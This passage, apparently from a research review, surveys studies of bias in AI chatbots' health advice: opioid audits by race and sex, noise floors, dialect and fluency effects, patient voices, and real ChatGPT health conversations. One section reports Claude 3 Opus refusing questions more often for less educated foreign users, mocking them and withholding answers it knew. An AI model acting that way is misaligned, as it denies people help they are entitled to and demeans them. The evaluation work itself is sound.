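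Six differences remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons only within each model, and all favored Black patients. Four were pain ratings that were higher by about 0.15 to 0.17 points, too little to matter clinically. The other two seem more important. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids about 10 percentage points more often to Black men and Black women than to White men.

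Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. On the Q-Pain cases, Google's Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose to White men in 6% of responses, and Meta's Llama 3.2 did so in 93%. Results also changed with how a model was run. When Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 through an online service instead of on their own computer, it recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often. The two copies differed in numerical precision, software and prompt format, so it is unclear which of these caused the change.

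The audit offers good evidence that the models rated pain equally across groups but much weaker evidence that they treated groups equally, because its opioid results are much less precise. In the first study, the models could have recommended strong opioids about 20 percentage points less often for one group without the audit detecting it. The second study was considerably more precise. It ruled out differences of 10 points or more for most opioid comparisons on the Q-Pain cases, but a few differences could have been as large as 16 points, which would matter to patients.

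The cases also had limits. An expert recommended offering a low dose of an opioid in all 50 Q-Pain cases, so they can't show whether a model correctly withholds opioids from some groups but not others. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered these cases offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly offer one to other groups more often. No clinician reviewed the six cases from the first study. All the prompts were in English and required very short answers, which might hide bias that a longer explanation would reveal. The researchers also wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first study's results. The commercial models were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are small and cheap, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

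However, other research has reached similar results on race. Young and Matthews describe an earlier audit of GPT-4 and Gemini by an unrelated team, Cameron Young and colleagues, which used 40 real cases. Race and sex did not affect the models' pain ratings or their choice and dose of opioid. Young and Matthews also describe a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only by name. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose the most striking comparisons afterward. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing.

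A 2026 triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues had more mixed results. They compared changes in priority with what had happened to the patients, to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. According to Young and Matthews, a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness, substance use, age and frequent visits to the emergency department all led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

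### The noise floor

An audit can seem to find bias when a model is merely inconsistent. In an imaginary audit of 1,000 emergency cases, each with a male and a female version, the model gives the two versions different urgency ratings in 90 cases, a flip rate of 9%. When the auditor resubmits the male versions unchanged, the ratings change in 80 cases, or 8%. The gap is only one percentage point, and with this many cases chance alone could easily shift it by two points in either direction, so the audit provides no good evidence that the patient's sex mattered.

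The auditor should also check which way the answers changed. If the woman was rated less urgent in 46 of the 90 cases and more urgent in 44, that looks like noise. If she was rated less urgent in 70 and more urgent in 20, women are at a real disadvantage, because random changes would almost never split so unevenly. The flip rate is 9% in both examples, so comparing it with the noise floor would miss the bias in the second.

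Noise floors vary widely. Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), whose results Young and Matthews summarize, measured how often clinical AI agents changed their decision when they received the same prompt again. One agent did so in 8.7% of pairs overall, but its floor was 2.2% for decisions about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs such as opioids. Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A 9% flip rate after changing the patient's identity would therefore be strong evidence of an identity effect in the model with the lowest floor, but no evidence of one in the model with the highest.

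It is also easy to measure the floor wrongly. Many models accept a seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices, and two prompts with the same seed tend to get more similar answers. An auditor who uses the same seed for both patients but a new seed to measure the floor will make the model look too fair. Young and Matthews calculated the flip rate both ways:

| Model | Same patient, new seed (noise floor) | Different patient, same seed | Different patient, new seed |
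|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 5.7% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 7.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

*How often the decision about strong opioids changed when the prompt stated race and sex (Young and Matthews).*

The fair comparison is between the first and last columns of figures. Changing the patient's identity flipped slightly more decisions than sending the same prompt again, but the difference was under two percentage points for every model. In the second study, the typical difference was half a percentage point.

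Noise can't explain all the earlier findings. Young and Matthews had themselves found in a previous audit that swapping the patient's gender changed triage decisions 9.9% to 43.8% of the time, depending on the model. The lower figure could be mostly noise, but the higher one is well above any noise floor that Bellibatlu and colleagues report. Random changes also don't consistently favor one group, so they could not easily produce the higher odds of a mental health referral for homeless patients or the extra scans for rich ones.

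### Why the audits disagree

Many of these audits are compatible because they varied different things about the patient. Young and Matthews changed only race and sex, while the most consistent findings from 2025 concern income, housing and gender identity. Jarrett and colleagues tested both kinds of attribute and found harm linked to homelessness but not to race. The evidence for unequal treatment is therefore stronger for poor, homeless and transgender patients than for racial minorities in general, though the emergency audit reported differences for Black patients.

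Newer models also seem to do better on some tests. Q-Pain found significant differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, while Young and Matthews found no such disadvantage when they tested newer models on the same cases. Some of those models may have been trained on the Q-Pain cases, but that would affect every version of a case alike. Step-by-step reasoning may also help. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to use it, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men shrank from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level.

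But newer models still show clear patterns when asked to choose between people from different groups. Wang and colleagues gave seven models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, descriptions of two ten-year-olds, told them all other conditions were equal, and asked which child had a higher risk of obesity. The models chose the child from a low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions. Most also chose Black and Hispanic children over White children on most topics. When one child lived in a city and the other in the countryside, Western models tended to pick the rural child and Chinese models the urban one.

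Poverty is one of the strongest predictors of childhood obesity, so the models may have been repeating accurate statistics. But those statistics are little help in comparing two children who are alike in every other way, and a parent might take the answer as a judgment about their own child. Asking a model to choose between two people prompts group comparisons that might never appear in advice about one patient. Similarly, Vohra and Ravikiran found that asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the applicants' identities did.

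The choice of identity cue can also affect the results. With name cues, Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than White men's. But Young and Matthews used two White male names, and nearly all of the gap came from one of them, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's and 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An audit with only one name per group could have reported a reaction to the name "Greg Baker" as a racial difference. These gaps are tiny, and the researchers did not formally test them, but a single name could also produce a larger gap.

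As noted earlier, the measured gap between racial groups can reverse when the cue used to signal race changes. Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found this using 14.8 million prompts. Young and Matthews report that, in that study, different cues for the same group changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. A name can suggest age, class and region as well as race, while an explicit label may make a model answer more carefully. That could explain why the small differences in favor of Black patients were weaker when Young and Matthews used names. Neither kind of cue is right for every audit, so auditors would do best to use the cues that the chatbot will actually encounter, with several examples of each.

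### From written cases to real patients

A well-designed counterfactual audit can show that a model would treat two patients differently because of their identity, but not how often this happens, which depends on what the model is told or infers about real patients. Doctors' notes rarely begin with a person's race. Many people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms never mention their race, although the chatbot may still infer it. Most of these audits also told the model to act as a doctor or gave it a doctor's task, so they are weaker evidence of how it treats someone asking for advice at home.

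Small details in a written case can hide or create differences in how models respond to patients. In a pilot study, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the case. Two of the four models repeated that rating every time, and the other two did so in 61% and 83% of responses. An audit would find no bias in these repeated ratings, because the model hasn't assessed the pain itself. Real records also contain details that test vignettes leave out, such as stigmatizing language about the patient. Young and Matthews cite research in which one sentence of such language made models recommend less aggressive treatment.

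A patient's identity should sometimes change the advice they receive, and Chang and colleagues included cases where it should. One was a bisexual man who had recently had sex without a condom. He might have benefited from doxycycline, an antibiotic that can prevent some sexually transmitted infections when taken after sex, but none of the four models suggested it. If a model gave a straight man the same incomplete advice, a test that only checked whether the answers matched would miss the problem. Homelessness can also be medically relevant, since a patient with nowhere to store insulin needs different advice. When advice differs by identity, someone with medical knowledge therefore has to judge whether the difference helps or harms the patient.

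Patient outcomes would be stronger evidence of harm than the advice alone. If a model advises against a scan for a low-income patient, a doctor may overrule it and order one anyway, or the patient may never have needed one. Few audits can check for either possibility, because their patients are invented. Jarrett and colleagues improve on these audits by using real outcomes, but even those can't show what would have happened if doctors had followed the model's advice.

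Testing models one at a time can also miss differences between them. If a poorly funded clinic used Llama 3.2 and a wealthy hospital used Gemma 3, poorer and richer patients could get very different opioid doses for the same pain, even if each model treated its own patients equally and passed its audit.

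## Do people get worse answers because of how they write or speak?

In many tests, they do. People's spelling, dialect and tone reveal a lot about them, and several studies have found that language models answer less accurately when a message sounds less educated, less fluent or less like a medical textbook. But most of these tests used older or smaller models. Rewriting a message in another style can also change what it says, so it is hard to tell whether a model handles some ways of writing poorly or the messages themselves are less clear.

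### The same question from a different person

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) gave three models a short autobiography of the user before each multiple-choice question. The 817 questions from TruthfulQA test whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the 1,000 from SciQ are science exam questions. GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies, including those of less educated people who speak poor English, and the researchers adapted others from the web pages of real PhD students. The biographies state where people come from and often how educated they are, so the study tests a mix of writing style and stated background, whereas the other audits either label a patient or change only the wording.

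The biographies affected Claude 3 Opus the most. It answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly without a biography, 91.7% for a less educated American, 94.8% for an educated Iranian and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. The two traits together lowered accuracy by 26 points, though neither alone lowered it by more than four. With a different set of biographies, accuracy for less educated Iranians was about 80%, so the size of the drop depends on the details of the biography.

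The results for the other two models were less consistent. GPT-4's science score barely changed in the same comparison and fell by only two or three points with the second set of biographies. Llama 3 8B scored 12 to 23 points lower with all four biographies in the first set, including the educated American's, so something other than education or origin must have affected it.

Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, but in under 1% of those to educated users. Some responses imitated broken English. An earlier version of their paper quotes Claude telling a user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude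 often answered the same question correctly for other people, so it was withholding information it had. The topics it avoided with some less educated users from Iran or Russia included women's health and drugs. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreign users no more often than they refused questions without a biography.

All three models date from early 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated this test on current models, so it is unclear whether newer versions of Claude still do this. Few people start a chat by describing their background, but a chatbot's memory of earlier chats can provide much the same information.

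### Dialect and second-language English

The best-known evidence on dialect alone comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked what each speaker was like. The models associated African American English with more negative traits. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports that the models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical murder trials, chose the death penalty for them more often. Training on human feedback made the models describe African Americans more favorably when a prompt mentioned race, but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect.

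Later tests suggest that this prejudice has not gone away. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate 2,019 pairs of tweets that said the same thing in both dialects. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and as more aggressive. The gap grew when the models rated both versions side by side, as they might when a manager asks a chatbot to compare applicants. Unlike in the 2024 study, naming the dialect made the bias worse.

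A model that is biased against a speaker doesn't necessarily give that speaker worse answers. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open models to continue sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. When users said they were Black, the models refused more often. When the instruction was in African American English or Singaporean English, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, but also more negative, especially about religion and politics. Haq and Saldías think safety training makes models react to explicit identity words but not to dialect. However, they used only one instruction per dialect, and the dialect versions included a request for help while the standard version did not, which may explain some of the difference.

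Models also tend to move users toward standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models tested preferred standard English when continuing texts in the dialect. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". A chatbot helping someone with a song lyric or a message to a friend could replace some of their dialect with standard English. Haq and Saldías cite two likely causes from other research. African American English makes up less than 0.2% of documents in major training datasets, and the software that scores answers during tuning often gives standard English higher scores.

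Second-language speakers may get weaker help with writing, one of the main things they might want from a chatbot. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a model to translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open models, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. For each aspect of fluency that affected quality, answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher when the request was one point better on a four-point scale. By comparison, answers from a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

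The answers rarely repeated users' spelling mistakes, but they tended to copy weak organization and limited vocabulary. A person who asks for a better email may get one with correct spelling but a muddled argument. Answer quality depended most on the request's spelling and punctuation and on how well it developed its ideas. A request with poorly developed ideas may give the model less to work with, so the lower quality may not be purely a penalty for being foreign. The scores are imprecise because the judging model's ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

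### Typos and tone in medical messages

It is easier to judge whether a change of style should affect a chatbot's answer when the question is medical. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took about 200 cases from Reddit and from cancer patients' messages to their doctors, and removed any in which the patient's sex was medically relevant. They changed each remaining case in nine ways and asked four models for advice. Another model recorded whether the advice was to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. The researchers subtracted the noise floor from any changes in the advice.

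| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Changed toward less care | Wrongly changed toward less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| More colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| More uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

*Percentage points above the noise floor, averaged over four models (Gourabathina and colleagues, 2025).*

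Typing everything in lower case clearly led the models to recommend less care. Typos also changed the advice, but did not clearly reduce the care recommended. Some changes affected women more than men. When the researchers added extra spaces, for example, the models made about 7% more errors for women. Models were also more likely to wrongly tell women that they didn't need to see a clinician. But Gourabathina and colleagues describe their results as evidence that the models are brittle, and do not claim that a particular style always pushes the advice in one direction. Llama 3 8B, a small model, made the changes to gender and tone and also classified all the advice, so some of the measured shifts may be due to its mistakes.

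*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), by some of the same researchers, compared five models with ten physicians on cases with changes of gender or tone, but not typos. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were newer than those in the first study but not current. This time the more common mistake was recommending unnecessary care.

Slightly more tentative wording could lead models to recommend too much care or too little. When a message from a patient with stomach pain after a spicy lunch was reworded to sound more tentative, all five models recommended a test that physicians thought unnecessary. When a cancer patient who had trouble swallowing sounded more tentative, four of the five stopped recommending a visit that physicians thought necessary.

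The researchers also compared physicians and models on only the cases in which most physicians gave the same advice before and after the change. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points in these cases, while the models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 points (MedGemma) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1). This comparison favors the physicians, because the researchers chose cases in which most of them were consistent. Without this filter, changes of gender lowered accuracy by about two points for both the physicians and Llama 3.3, but by 15 points for DeepSeek-R1. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did in response to changes in gender and style.

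The newer benchmark offers less evidence that women get worse answers. Most differences in accuracy between female and male patients were not statistically significant. The exception was MedGemma, which was less accurate for women when deciding whether a patient should see a clinician.

### The same illness in three voices

Patients describe illness differently from doctors, in content as well as tone. They mention the rent, the son who drove them to the clinic and the prayers they tried first. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, tested whether this affects diagnosis and treatment. They took 1,000 cases from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and had a model retell each one in a clinical voice, a socioeconomic voice focused on money and work, and a cultural voice that used family, tradition and bodily metaphors. No retelling used a demographic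 label. In a second pass, a model checked for missing facts, and three physicians who reviewed 300 of the retellings found no facts missing or altered.

Twelve open models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. On average, the two patient voices led to 26% more wrong answers than the clinical voice, and every model did worse with them. The gap was no smaller for larger models, but the largest had only 24 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have.

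In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become rude and forgetful over eight months, struggles to find words and has accused a customer of witchcraft. He has Pick's disease, a dementia that affects behavior and language. The main alternative diagnosis is Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. Singh and colleagues compared 11 models' answers to two versions of the case, leaving out a twelfth model that often failed to follow instructions. In the clinical version, he "denies" hallucinations, and eight models chose Pick's disease. In the cultural version, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and only two models chose Pick's disease, while eight chose Lewy body dementia.

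Singh and colleagues conclude that the models mistook a metaphor for a symptom. That can't be the whole explanation, because the result was exactly the same in the socioeconomic version, where the shopkeeper says only that he "ain't seeing things". The models got the answer wrong even though this version ended with the complete original case in clinical language, including the statement that he had no hallucinations.

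The researchers admit that voice may not be the only cause of the gap. The patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, usually added details such as a home remedy, and often left out the patient's exact age. They were also in the first person rather than the third, and the model that wrote them used a setting that makes its wording more random. Singh and colleagues found that length and added details made no measurable difference, and that missing ages explained only a small part of the gap. In 84 cases where the socioeconomic version happened to include the whole original text, the gap was still 6.8 points. They couldn't separate the effect of voice from that of first-person narration or the random wording.

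The retellings also don't show how real communities talk. The shopkeeper complains that the names of things hide from him "like shy birds in a thicket", and the physicians rated the cultural voice the least realistic of the three. The study is good evidence that models struggle with medical facts embedded in a personal story, but weaker evidence about the patients of any particular clinic.

### Rewriting the patient's account

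In the most successful remedy, the model first rewrote the patient's account as a short clinical note, then answered from the note alone. Singh and colleagues compared this with telling the model to ignore the patient's style, asking it to reason step by step, and having it enter the facts in a fixed form.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
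| Ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Ignore style and reason step by step | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Fill in a form first | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a clinical note first | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

*Accuracy averaged over 11 models, with the gap in percentage points (Singh and colleagues).*

The instruction to ignore style narrowed the gap only by lowering accuracy for the clinical voice, and accuracy for the patient voices did not improve. This is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. The form roughly halved the gap but lowered accuracy for everyone. Rewriting also halved the gap, while raising accuracy for the patient voices by about four points and lowering it for the clinical voice by only about one.

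Still, rewriting helped the patient voices no more than step-by-step reasoning did, and reasoning also helped the clinical voice. Someone who cares mainly about how many patients get a correct answer might prefer reasoning, even though it leaves a much larger gap between the voices. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two but have not tested this.

Rewriting also introduces errors. When the models rewrote patient accounts, 34% of the notes gave a numerical age that was not in the original, typically off by eight years. Between a fifth and a third of the notes contained an invented measurement or dose, depending on the voice. A clinic that used this method would need to keep the patient's own words next to the note so that a clinician could spot invented details, such as a blood pressure reading.

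### Other languages and spoken questions

The gaps are probably larger for people who don't write in English at all, though not for every language. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three leading models on reading comprehension in 12 languages. Only GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian came close to human accuracy. No model did so in English, so English speakers don't always get the best results. The study also found that models need much more training text to reach similar accuracy in languages with non-Latin scripts.

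Models seem to do worst in languages with little training text, which would explain GPT-4o's low scores in Wolof. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, reports that models trained mostly on English make more errors and are less safe in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. It also describes a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models did well on questions about the United States but much worse on questions in Amharic about Ethiopia.

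Both problems could affect the quality of health advice, although these results do not measure it. A model that misinterprets the question may give advice for the wrong symptom, and a model with little information about local life may recommend a medicine or clinic that isn't available to the user. A safeguard that works in English may also fail to detect a suicidal message in Burmese.

Spoken questions can go wrong before the language model receives them, because many voice assistants first turn speech into text and give the model only the text. If a caller says "I can't feel my left arm" and the software transcribes it as "I can feel my left arm", the model may give a sensible answer to the wrong question. Haq and Saldías note that speech recognition performs unequally across varieties of English, but there is little recent evidence on particular assistants. *Factors modulating perception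 and production of speech by AI tools* tested how well Amazon's Alexa understands human speakers, but all of them spoke a variety of American English associated with white people in the Midwest. The study calls dialect a crucial question for future work. Without error rates by accent, nobody can tell how many callers an assistant misunderstands, or whether newer software works equally well for all accents.

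### Unclear messages and poor readers

Some messages justify a less certain answer because they leave out important details. If a patient writes only that their chest burns, the cause could be heartburn or a heart attack. If a careful doctor would have the same trouble, a model that is less accurate on such messages isn't treating anyone unfairly, even if some groups send more of these messages than others.

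This defense fails when the relevant information is the same. Putting a message in lower case removes none of its facts, so if the medical advice changes more than random variation would explain, that is an error by the model. The defense also fails for Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test, in which the science questions did not change. Knowing that the user left school early might justify explaining the answer more simply, but the correct answer is still the same.

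Retold stories are harder to judge, but the rewriting experiment helps. A model that got a case wrong in the patient's words often got it right after rewriting them as a clinical note. So the message must have contained the information, and the model must have been able to use it. Part of the improvement came from adding a standard version of the question at the end. But where the patient's account already included that standard question, rewriting still narrowed the gap by 3.3 points. Much of the remaining gap seems to come from facts the model dropped while rewriting, which is also a failure of reading.

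Comparing the models with human readers would help settle the rest. Physicians confirmed that Singh and colleagues' retellings preserved the facts, but they did not try to diagnose the patients from them. If doctors also did nine or ten points worse with the patient voices, it would be harder to blame the models alone. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, physicians did give their own advice, and it varied less than that of most of the models, at least in response to small changes of tone and gender.

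Many of these tests also leave out clarifying questions, the obvious response to an unclear message. The exam-style tests make the model choose an answer, so they can't distinguish a model that misreads the patient from one that would have asked whether the pain spreads to the arm. Asking would make unclear messages less dangerous, but Zhou and colleagues point out that people who write less fluent English would need more turns, time and effort to get an equally good answer.

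## Who is put at risk in real health conversations, and do safeguards protect everyone alike?

The people most at risk seem to be those who ask about their own illnesses and those whose circumstances make ordinary advice dangerous. Safeguards don't protect everyone alike. Chatbots often give vulnerable people the same advice as anyone else, and in one recent study they were less careful with people who are heavier than with people who are thin. Some of this evidence comes from real conversations, whereas most counterfactual audits use invented patients. But language models rated most of the answers, and the researchers did not track what happened to the users afterward.

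### What went wrong in 15,555 conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories and state their age and gender. The 1,252 participants had 202,590 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026, of which 15,555 were about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was given each health reply with the messages just before it, and rated how likely the advice was to cause harm, how serious the harm would be and how well the reply guarded against it. It then gave the reply an overall safety score from 1 to 7. The researchers scored each conversation by its worst reply and counted 3 or below as high-risk.

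Most conversations scored well, with a median of 6 in every country. But 20.6% of health conversations were high-risk in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. In each country, more than half of the people who asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation.

Risk depended mostly on the kind of question. Depending on the country, 40–48% of conversations about managing a condition or its treatment were high-risk, compared with 33–40% of those about symptoms and test results, 23–34% of those about emotional wellbeing, and 8–12% of those about general health information.

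To find out what had gone wrong, one of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and sorted the failures into five types:

| Failure | Share of high-risk conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or harmful advice | 48% | Advising against tuberculosis screening for a baby exposed to the disease |
| No referral to a professional | 44% | Listing only harmless causes of chest pain during exertion |
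| Harmful treatment or remedy | 25% | Giving a pregnant user specific doses without telling her to consult anyone |
| Reinforcing harm or dependence | 25% | Acting as the main support for someone in severe, long-term distress |
| Unsafe diagnosis | 25% | Suggesting diet and exercise for severe anemia that needed urgent care |

*Some conversations had more than one failure (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella).*

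Referrals were missing from 61% of the high-risk conversations from India but only 19% of those from Nigeria, where wrong or harmful advice was more common. These percentages are rough, since there were only about 30 conversations from each country. Referrals only help people who can reach a clinic.

Risk varied little by age or gender when Gemini scored the replies in isolation. Women asked about symptoms more often than men in India, Brazil and Pakistan, but the overall high-risk rate was almost the same for both. The effect of age was weak, and its direction varied by country.

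Nigeria was the exception on gender, with 27.7% of women's health conversations rated high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's. The researchers don't explain this gap. Nigerian women asked about a dependent, such as a child, in 11% of their health conversations, compared with 1% for men, but this can't explain the whole gap. Some of it would remain even if all those conversations had been high-risk. Only 159 Nigerian participants asked about health, so a few heavy users may have affected the result.

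The share of conversations that were high-risk generally rose with newer models. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, it increased from 11% to 29% in India and from 5% to 30% in Nigeria, with similar increases in the other two countries. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, but few conversations used that model. The increase may be because newer models refuse less and keep people talking for longer. Longer conversations would raise the share even if individual replies were no worse, because one bad reply is enough to make a conversation high-risk.

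GPT-5 mini had a high-risk rate of 30–41%, compared with 19–24% for the larger GPT-5. If people who don't pay get the smaller versions more often, they also get riskier advice. The data predate OpenAI's July 2026 health models, so these rates may not apply to ChatGPT today.

### Advice that is safe for most people but not for this one

Context-aware safety means judging whether an answer is safe for a particular user, given what the system knows about them. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much zolpidem, a sleeping pill, would be dangerous to take. The answer is harmless for most people, but it could endanger someone with depression.

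In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a user's circumstances change the safety of an answer. They asked people with experience in health care or financial advice to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a chronic illness, debts and nobody to turn to. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered common health and money questions that contained no personal details. OpenAI's o3 then scored every answer twice on a seven-point scale, once with the client's profile and once without it.

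The answers scored about 5 ("safe") when they were judged without a user profile. The same answers scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable. Safety tests that leave out the user's circumstances therefore seem to produce scores that fit fairly fortunate users.

Users can't fully solve this problem by saying more about themselves. When the researchers put up to five facts about the client into the question, scores for the most vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point lower than the scores o3 gave without the profile. Choosing better facts would probably not have helped much, because regular chatbot users said they would mention nearly the same five facts about their health that the professionals considered most relevant. No experts checked o3's scores, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their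 size.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same idea to real users. A model built a profile from each person's earlier conversations, listing lasting facts that could affect their health, such as illnesses, habits and money problems. Gemini then rescored the later replies using this profile. They could do this for 5,657 conversations, which were already riskier than average.

| Country | High-risk in isolation | High-risk once context is known |
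|---|---|---|
| India | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 36.5% | 51.1% |

*Health conversations by users who had earlier disclosed something relevant to their health (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella).*

The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in every country. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk, or roughly 1,000, turned out to be high-risk for the person asking. Only 6–10% of those that had looked high-risk turned out to be low-risk.

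The high-risk rate for fitness and lifestyle advice rose the most, from 28–38% to 55–68%, although this advice had been among the safest kinds in isolation. In one conversation, ChatGPT recommended heavy exercises for muscle tone to a user who had earlier mentioned surgery on the small intestine, which made a hernia or internal tearing a serious danger. In another, it encouraged someone to grow closer to a relative who had abused them as a child.

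ChatGPT may not have had all of this information. Its memory stores only some of what people tell it, while the profiles drew on everything users had disclosed before. The instructions for the second round also allowed Gemini to take off a point for highly vulnerable users, which caused some of the drop. But Gemini also rated the harm as more likely and more severe, and the definitions for those ratings hadn't changed, so the point deduction can't explain the whole effect.

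### Why older users faced more hidden risk

Differences by age appeared once Gemini had the context. In Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, scores fell by about 0.5 points for the youngest users and 0.9 for the oldest, but India had no such pattern. Across all four countries, conversations by users aged 36 and over were 1.46 times as likely to become high-risk as those by users aged 18 to 25, after adjustment for the kind of question and the original score. Context also lowered women's scores more than men's in India, Brazil and Nigeria, but lowered men's scores more in Pakistan.

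Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute these differences to what people disclose rather than to ChatGPT treating the groups differently. Older users, and women in most of the countries, mentioned more chronic illness, medication and distress. If this is right, the impact is unequal because ChatGPT gives ordinary advice to everyone, and that advice is more often dangerous for people who are already ill. The explanation is plausible, but the study can't rule out unequal treatment because it did not compare answers to the same question from people of different ages.

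The participants were also paid volunteers from an online work platform, and most of those in India and Pakistan were young men, so the rates can't be treated as national averages. The researcher who checked Gemini's ratings looked for concrete failures in the conversations it had flagged, so the check provides little evidence about the dangerous replies Gemini missed. A high-risk score doesn't mean anyone was hurt, since the user may have ignored the advice or asked a doctor.

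The study does not compare users by education or language either, although both could affect whether someone recognizes a bad answer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases. But that test used written cases, so it can't show who would have stayed at home as a result. A trial could test this by having people with different levels of schooling use a chatbot to decide whether to seek care, then comparing their decisions.

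### Eating disorders and the stereotype of the thin white woman

Advice about food and weight is especially hard for context-aware safeguards to handle. People with eating disorders may see extreme weight loss as a personal goal rather than a symptom, so they may ask for diet tips without mentioning an illness. The US National Eating Disorders Association took the chatbot Tessa offline after it gave these users harmful weight loss tips, as Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025) recount in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*.

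In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models recognize the danger, using 97 real questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. A typical question asks how to lose 20 pounds in a month to reach a "UGW", forum slang for ultimate goal weight. Three open models, Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6, answered each question on its own and with 16 short biographies of the user. The biographies varied the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. About 70% also mentioned an eating disorder.

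Anthropic's Claude graded each answer on seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behavior or helping to hide symptoms. The researchers combined these grades into a safety score out of 100. High-risk grades were about twice as common when the models were given only the question, so the models often failed to recognize the forum's slang and the fears expressed in the post. When a biography mentioned an eating disorder, the score was 10 to 14 points higher than without a biography. The models refused to answer in only 0.04% of cases, so nearly all of this improvement came from better answers. However, the models became worse at challenging false beliefs about who gets eating disorders.

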